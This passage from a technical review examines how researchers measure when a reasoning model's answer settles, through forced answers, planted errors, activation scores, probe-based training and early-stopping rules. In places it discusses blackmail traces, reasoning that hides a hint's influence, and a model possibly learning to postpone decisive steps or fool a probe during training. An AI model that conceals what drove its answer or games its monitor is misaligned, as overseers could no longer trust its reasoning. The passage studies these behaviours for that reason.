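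The rise in wrong answers on harder tasks also needs a baseline, because even continuations from an unedited step sometimes end in a wrong answer, and more often on tasks the model finds hard. Jia and Mu do have evidence that the planted errors had an effect, since words from the planted text reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

They attribute 98.8% of the variation their model explains to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. But their own results suggest the kind of edit can matter a great deal. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with at most 24.2% for edits to the wording.

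A planted error also isn't a mistake the model would have made itself. *Thought Branches* tested the effect of sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Inserting sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had almost no effect on the final choice. Sentences the model produced when resampled from the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. *Thought Branches* slides from 2026 suggest that the model disregards or corrects text it wouldn't have written.

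A high recovery rate from planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. A more realistic test would sample the next sentence many times from the same prefix, keep the samples in which the model makes a real mistake, and continue from each of those. This requires more samples when mistakes are rare. If the model makes a mistake in 2% of samples, it takes about 5,000 samples to collect 100 mistakes, though each sample is only a sentence long.

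### "The meaning stayed the same, so the model computed nothing"

Two identical responses have identical embeddings, however differently the reasoning model arrived at them.

Text can also support computation without adding any meaning. A model computes a new set of activations for every token in its input and can use them when processing later tokens, so even a row of dots lets it do more computation. Because the model can't write down intermediate results in the dots, they allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of steps.

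*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small models trained on artificial problems could solve some of them only when allowed to produce meaningless filler tokens before answering. The models needed specially designed training to learn to use the filler. Ryan Greenblatt has since found a similar effect in recent general-purpose models, which solve more mathematics problems without visible reasoning when the prompt repeats the problem or adds filler.

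The effect depends on the model and the filler. In Ballon and colleagues' control experiment, random tokens brought almost no gain for five open-weight models. Random tokens may distract a model in a way that dots or a repeated question don't, or those models may not have learned to use the extra tokens. In either case, a model may still have done useful work while writing a passage that repeats earlier text.

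Measuring activations over the course of a trace might seem to solve the problem. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided traces into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the activations in each. If hₙ is the average for segment n, and N is the number of segments, they compute three scores at each layer and average them over layers:

- net change: |h_N − h₁| / N
- cumulative change: the sum of |hₙ − hₙ₋₁| over all steps from one segment to the next
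- aligned change: the average cosine similarity between each of those steps and the overall change from h₁ to h_N

Suppose, as an invented two-dimensional example, that the averages for three segments are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The net change is 5/3, or about 1.7, and the cumulative change is 3 + 4 = 7. The two steps have similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the overall change, so the aligned change is 0.7.

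Vilas and colleagues tested three models with about 14 billion parameters each on science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems. Correct traces tended to have more net change, less cumulative change and more aligned change than incorrect ones. The AUROCs for distinguishing the two were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. They interpret this as correct reasoning moving more directly towards its final state than incorrect reasoning does.

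Length could produce the same pattern. If every step had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others, for example, the activations would move in no consistent direction.

| Segments | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 16 | 0.25 |

The longer trace looks worse on all three scores, although it moves in exactly the same way. Dividing by the number of segments doesn't remove the effect of length from net change. Since models often write more on problems they get wrong, the scores could partly measure length or difficulty. Comparing correct and incorrect traces of similar length for the same problem would show how much of the pattern remains.

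These scores also can't show that a flat stretch contains useful computation. Activations change whenever the model processes different tokens, whether or not the change helps it answer. A better test is to remove the later text, or replace it with neutral filler of the same length, and compare the model's answers with those from the original trace. If the answer is the same either way, the experimenter can ask a related question. For example, after the model has settled the trip for four friends, the experimenter could ask what three friends should do. Better answers from the full trace would mean that the later reasoning contributed something that didn't show up in the original curve.

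### "The answer settled late, so the reasoning is faithful"

If the answer changes until the last few sentences, the model can't simply be explaining a conclusion it would have given at the start. But this concerns only timing. *Drop the Act* separates three meanings of faithfulness:

- Temporal: does the model stop writing once its answer is available?
- Logical: do the written steps support the answer?
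- Causal: did the written steps cause the computation behind it?

A valid proof followed by three pages of repetition is logically sound but fails the first test. Bachmann and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-0.6B that passes this test but is logically unsound, because the correct answer appears late and doesn't follow from the derivation.

Reasoning can influence the answer and still leave out the real reason for it. *Thought Branches* gave a 14-billion-parameter distilled model MMLU questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong option. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, it took one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the trace up to a given sentence, and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

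The model chose the hinted answer more often as the borrowed prefix got longer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had shifted many small decisions. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often across the traces when the model had seen a hint. A convergence curve for such a trace would show an answer emerging gradually, as in honest reasoning, but a reader would not learn what had pushed the model toward that answer.

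Some of this rise occurs because the study chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer, and traces selected by their final answer tend to move towards it. A comparison with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint added. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because the prefixes could steer a model that had never seen the hint.

To test whether reasoning is faithful, an experimenter has to check whether the steps support the answer, change individual steps to see whether the answer changes too, and vary anything in the prompt that might influence the model without appearing in its reasoning. Measuring the convergence point doesn't replace any of these tests.

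### What happens when models train on the measure

*Drop the Act* also uses forced answers to reduce the reasoning that comes after the first correct forced answer. It trains a probe on a base model's activations to recognize those later steps, then freezes the probe and the base model. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes eight attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward unless the probe's average score is too high.

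The model never receives the request for a forced answer, and the probe can't adapt to it. The table compares this method with the same training without the probe. The figures are the share of traces the probe flagged for the first three sets, and the average share of planning blocks it flagged for tool use.

| Questions | Number tested | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.6% | 0% |
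| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% |

The study reports reductions in flagged traces of 11% to 100%, but the 100% on GSM8K is a fall from three traces to none. Only the reduction on LiveCodeBench is clearly larger than sampling error. Shorter text doesn't explain that reduction, because a length penalty shortened the traces but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe's scores also rated 73% of the new traces as faithful, compared with 49% of the old ones.

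The measure doesn't distinguish useful checks from empty repetition, since both come after the first correct answer. Removing the checks could make the model less reliable. At the final LiveCodeBench checkpoint, the model trained with the probe solved about 24 of 131 problems, and the one trained without it solved about 28. That difference is too small to show harm, and the best accuracy recorded during training was higher with the probe (37%) than without it (30%).

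A model could also improve its score by changing the order of its sentences. The target that the probe learns to recognize is

(T − c) / (T − 1)

where T is the number of steps and c is the first step after which the forced answer is correct. In the trip example, c is 4 and T is 8, so the ratio is 4/7. If the model mentioned the car's five seats before adding up its costs, c would be 5 and the ratio 3/7, with exactly the same sentences in the trace. A model under strong pressure could learn to postpone the decisive sentence, and its convergence curve would then flatten later without its reasoning becoming any more faithful.

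Wrong answers also distort the scores, because a trace that never reaches the correct answer scores zero. A step counts as performative only after a correct answer has become available, so some link between score and accuracy is built in. This helps explain a finding that *Drop the Act* presents as a confidence ritual. On LiveCodeBench, the third of traces with the highest scores were correct 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the third with the lowest scores.

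The study checked whether the model had learned to fool the probe by comparing the probe's scores with new forced answers. The probe separated the two kinds of trace perfectly (AUROC 1.000) before, during and after training. This is evidence against evasion, but the perfect score is surprising because the probe scored only 0.928 on held-out examples when first trained. Each condition also had only one training run. Anyone who trains on such a measure should evaluate the result with something the training didn't use, such as planted errors or a judge that checks the logic.

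### Tests for each inference

| Inference | Why it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An early forced answer means the model had already decided. | The request for an answer may trigger the final calculation. | Probe activations from the original trace, compare with another model reading the same text, then change the activations and see whether the answer changes. |
| No sign of the answer means no progress. | The model may be building up partial results, as in counting. | Probe for those partial results as well as the final answer. |
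| Reasoning after the convergence point did nothing. | A check that confirmed the answer might have overturned a wrong one. | Introduce an error before the check, then compare immediate answers with those after further reasoning. |
| A sentence is irrelevant if deleting it changes nothing. | The model may write the same idea again. | Resample until the idea stays out of the whole trace. |
| No change in meaning means no computation. | Embeddings don't measure activations, and even filler can help a model. | Replace the later text with filler or remove it, then ask the original question and a related one. |
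| A late answer means faithful reasoning. | The steps may not support the answer, or may hide what influenced it. | Check the logic, edit individual steps, and add or remove possible influences such as hints. |
| A better score after training means more faithful reasoning. | The model may drop useful checks or postpone the decisive step. | Use planted errors and judges that played no part in training. |

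## Using convergence to stop reasoning early

If much of a trace comes after the answer has settled, stopping when it settles would save time and money. But an experimenter finds the convergence point by looking back over the full trace, and a stopping rule has to predict from an unfinished trace that the answer won't change.

Suppose a model is choosing between A and B, and an experimenter forces an answer every 100 tokens. The answers are B, B, B, A, A, and the model finishes with A. A rule that stops after three matching answers ends the reasoning at the third B, so the user gets B. In another trace, the answers are B, B, B, B, B. Both traces begin with the same three answers, so no rule that uses only these answers can stop the second trace at that point and let the first one continue.

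### Rules that wait for matching answers

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* searched for a rule of this kind that works. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B first wrote complete traces for three sets of competition mathematics problems, using three random seeds. The study then forced answers throughout the saved traces and worked out where each of 3,520 rules would have stopped. The rules differed in:

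- how many of the latest answers they compared, from 1 to 30
- what share of those answers had to match (60%, 80% or 100%)
- how often they forced an answer
- how many tokens the model had to write first
- whether they ignored answers in an implausible form or with hesitant words such as "wait"

The study set three standards for stopping rules in advance. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point and required a saving of at least 10% of tokens. The loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points but required a 30% saving. On the problems set aside for choosing a rule, none of the 3,520 rules met any standard. Only 40 kept the loss within 1 point, and they saved at most 0.2% of tokens. On another set of problems, 478 rules met the strictest standard, so a study that used only those problems would have reported success.

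The 0.2% figure depends heavily on weighting. The study gave every combination of model, problem set and seed equal weight, although some contained only six or eight problems. With equal weight for each problem, 634 rules stayed within 1 point and the best of them saved 9.1%, just short of the standard.

The study forced an answer every 128 tokens, required the latest answers to all agree before stopping, and varied how many had to match. The table counts stops in traces that finished within the token limit.

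| Matching answers required | Tokens saved | Stops | Stops on an answer the trace later left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 3,167 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,037 | 33.7% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 2,888 | 20.5% |
| 12 | 32.0% | 2,045 | 10.6% |
| 24 | 12.9% | 887 | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8.2% | 611 | 7.2% |

When stopping required 12 matching answers, 216 stops came at an answer that the full trace later changed. In 155 of them, the answer was wrong and the model would have corrected it. In 16, the answer was right and the model would have replaced it with a wrong one. In the other 45, the model would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The study acknowledges that some imbalance is inevitable because over 90% of these traces ended correctly, so stopping early had more opportunities to lose a right final answer than to avoid a wrong one.

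The share in the last column probably levels off because the strictest rule can stop only long traces, which tend to come from harder problems. The rule needs thirty answers at intervals of 128 tokens, which span more than 3,700 tokens.

Some wrong answers also stay unchanged for longer than any practical stopping rule would require. On a trigonometry problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's forced answer was 0 at 27 consecutive cuts, up to token 1,728, before the model reached the correct answer of −24/25. On a problem asking what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the forced answer was the letter D from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question was not multiple choice. Two annotators examined 134 wrong stops from an exploratory run and judged that the model had really settled on the wrong answer in only 25% of them.

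Stopping based on confidence worked better than stopping based on agreement in the same experiment. DEER forces an answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. A threshold of 0.995 saved 28.2% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while a threshold of 0.95 saved 34.8% and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

Min and colleagues found confidence less reliable as a signal to stop. Across five models and five question sets, the first answer with confidence above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time. Their lower threshold may explain much of the disagreement. The two studies agree that matching answers are unreliable. Min and colleagues found that the first run of three matching answers was wrong 64% of the time, and in over half of those cases the model would have reached the correct answer if it had continued.

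### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, also checks whether the model is still writing anything new. They borrow the idea from semantic entropy, but compare steps within one trace instead of separate answers. The method works as follows:

1. Split the trace into steps at blank lines, merging short paragraphs.
2. Embed each new step and flag it if its cosine similarity to the previous step is above 0.35.
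3. At the first flagged step, force an answer and calculate the model's confidence in it.
4. Let the model continue reasoning until the next flagged step, then force another answer.
5. Stop if the first answer's confidence was above 0.98, the two answers match, and confidence hasn't fallen by more than 0.03. Otherwise, continue.

Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

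C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 (invented numbers), C is 0.96 and the model continues.

A similarity threshold of 0.35 would be low for most embedding models, but Min and colleagues trained theirs to separate repeated steps from new ones. In their test, repeated steps had an average similarity of 0.33 and new steps 0.18. Since the average repeat falls below the threshold, the detector probably misses many of them, which reduces the saving but doesn't cause wrong stops.

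PUMA also has a fallback for long traces. After 50 steps, it can stop a model that keeps repeating itself if any earlier forced answer had a confidence above 0.8.

The table compares PUMA with three rules that look only at answers, averaged over the five models. The token counts include forced answers.

| Method | What it checks | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | – | 67.6% | – |
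| Liu and Wang's rule | Matching answers | 29.1% | 85% |
| Dynasor | Matching answers and certainty | 62.2% | 8% |
| DEER | Confidence | 67.0% | 7% |
| PUMA | Repetition, matching answers and confidence | 68.3% | 26% |

PUMA's accuracy gain of 0.8 points over the full trace comes from giving each question set equal weight, even though the two AIME sets have 30 problems each and OlympiadBench has 675. Weighting every question equally turns the gain into a loss of about 0.4 points, which is still small relative to the 26% saving.

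The repetition detector's contribution to accuracy is less clear. Min and colleagues tried the same answer checks at every step, without the detector or the fallback. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.3% and the saving barely changed. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy fell by 4.9 points, but the saving rose from 28% to 43%, so this isn't a comparison at equal savings. Differences of about two points may also be noise, because Min and colleagues report that removing the fallback lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy by 2.0 points, even though they state that they didn't activate it for that model. The detector's clearest benefit is that PUMA forced only about a quarter as many answers as the version that checked at every step.

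Comparing each step with all earlier steps, instead of only the one before it, made the results worse. On two models, it turned an average gain of 1.3 points into a loss of 2.9, although it also saved more tokens. A useful step can resemble a much earlier one when the model returns to an equation to apply a new result.

### Bounding the risk of a wrong stop

None of these rules comes with a limit on how often it will stop wrongly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, set out to provide one. They train three probes on the model's activations:

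- The first predicts whether an answer forced now would be correct.
- The second predicts whether it would match the full-trace answer.
- The third looks for steps that propose an answer but add nothing new.

The reasoning stops when a probe's output, averaged over ten steps, passes a threshold.

They choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method, using calibration questions that were not used to train the probes. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) apply the same method to a simpler measure of risk. They call a question lost if the model answers it correctly after the full trace but incorrectly after an early stop.

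Suppose an operator is willing to lose 5% of questions. Starting with the most cautious threshold, the operator counts the losses, k, among n calibration questions and calculates

p = P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k)

The p-value is the probability of seeing so few losses if the true loss rate were 5%. If it is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next, less cautious one. The search ends at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed. A threshold can pass with at most one loss in 100 calibration questions, or 16 in 500. The fixed order matters because an operator who tested many thresholds and picked the best would sometimes pick one that did well only by chance.

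The operator can then be 95% confident that the true loss rate is at most 5%, provided later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Because the limit is an average, the rule could still lose far more than 5% of one difficult kind of question. Wu and colleagues' guarantee is less direct, because they bound the probe's average error instead of the share of lost questions. If the probe predicts agreement with the full-trace answer, the guarantee doesn't cover whether that answer is right.

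Wu and colleagues cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% without losing accuracy on a collection of difficult mathematics and science questions. The test had only 50 questions, too few to check a 5% limit closely. They saved up to 20% on three other question sets, using thresholds from the original collection. On these sets, the probe for agreement mostly stayed within its limits, but the probe for correctness was overconfident.

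Dong and colleagues tested more widely whether stopping rules transfer between tasks, using their own rules. When they calibrated a rule on one set of questions and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the losses below 5% in every pair.

### What the checks cost

In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning on a question about two people's ages. The correct answer is 109.

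| Reasoning tokens at the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

If the model stops reasoning once two forced answers match, it stops after 128 tokens with the wrong answer. Requiring three matching answers gives the right answer after 1,024 tokens, but this saves only 36 tokens of reasoning, and the seven forced answers use nearly that many.

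The software may also have to process the reasoning again at every check. An operator who runs the model can usually store the earlier computation and reuse it. A paid service may charge for the reasoning so far twice, once for the forced answer and again when the model resumes.

The next table applies Dong and colleagues' cost formula to this example, assuming a 50-token prompt. It compares a fixed limit of 768 tokens, which needs only one check, with a rule that checks at each cut and stops at 768 tokens. Costs are in output tokens. The full trace and its answer cost 1,065.

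| Price of a repeated prefix token, relative to an output token | Six checks | One check at a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 796 | 773 |
| 2.5% | 893 | 793 |
| 25% | 1,766 | 978 |

At the highest price, the rule with six checks costs 66% more than letting the model finish. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* counts the tokens in forced answers, which reduced the saving by 4 to 7 points at the settings it examined, but its calculation of the saving leaves out repeated prefixes. With checks at fixed intervals, the repeated prefixes contained 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the full traces.

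Token counts leave out the embeddings, which a separate model computes, so the fair comparison is running time. PUMA's detector took about 1% of the running time or less. Overall, PUMA was 1.4 times as fast as generating the full trace with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.28 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model. DEER was slower than generating the full trace with both models because it forced answers so often. Min and colleagues also spent about $2,000 on labelled examples to train the detector.

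Measuring a full convergence curve during generation would use more tokens than it could save. For example, with invented numbers, 20 responses of 300 tokens at a single cut use 6,000 tokens, more than a whole trace of 4,200. A practical rule for open-ended text would need a signal that takes less compute, such as repetition in the reasoning, and a way to tell whether two forced responses give the same advice. The main experiments described here all used questions with answers that software could check.

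### What a successful rule shows

A stopping rule that saves tokens without losing correct answers has predicted the model's output, but it may not have detected convergence. A fixed token limit can also save tokens safely, without using anything in the trace. Dong and colleagues compared other stopping rules with a fixed limit across 15 combinations of model and question set, choosing each rule to lose no more than 5% of questions. The fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average. A trained rule that used the forced answers, the model's confidence and words such as "wait" saved 22.7%. A rule based on matching answers saved less than the fixed limit in 14 of the 15 combinations.

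The trained rule saved 10 to 17 points more than the fixed limit on mathematics problems with the two Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro. Anyone who claims that a measure detects convergence should therefore compare it with a fixed limit at the same rate of lost answers.

Stopping rules also save tokens on questions the model would get wrong anyway, where stopping early can't lose a correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, these questions accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of the tokens the fixed limit saved. PUMA's fallback also saves tokens on such questions. In the three models that Min and colleagues analysed, 53–68% of the traces the fallback stopped had a wrong answer with or without the early stop.

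Correctly predicting that an answer won't change doesn't show why it is stable. The model may have recalled the answer before it started reasoning, finished the necessary calculation, or become stuck repeating a mistake. A stopping rule can treat these cases alike because stopping early doesn't change the answer in any of them. Distinguishing them requires experiments that change the reasoning, such as planting an error in it.
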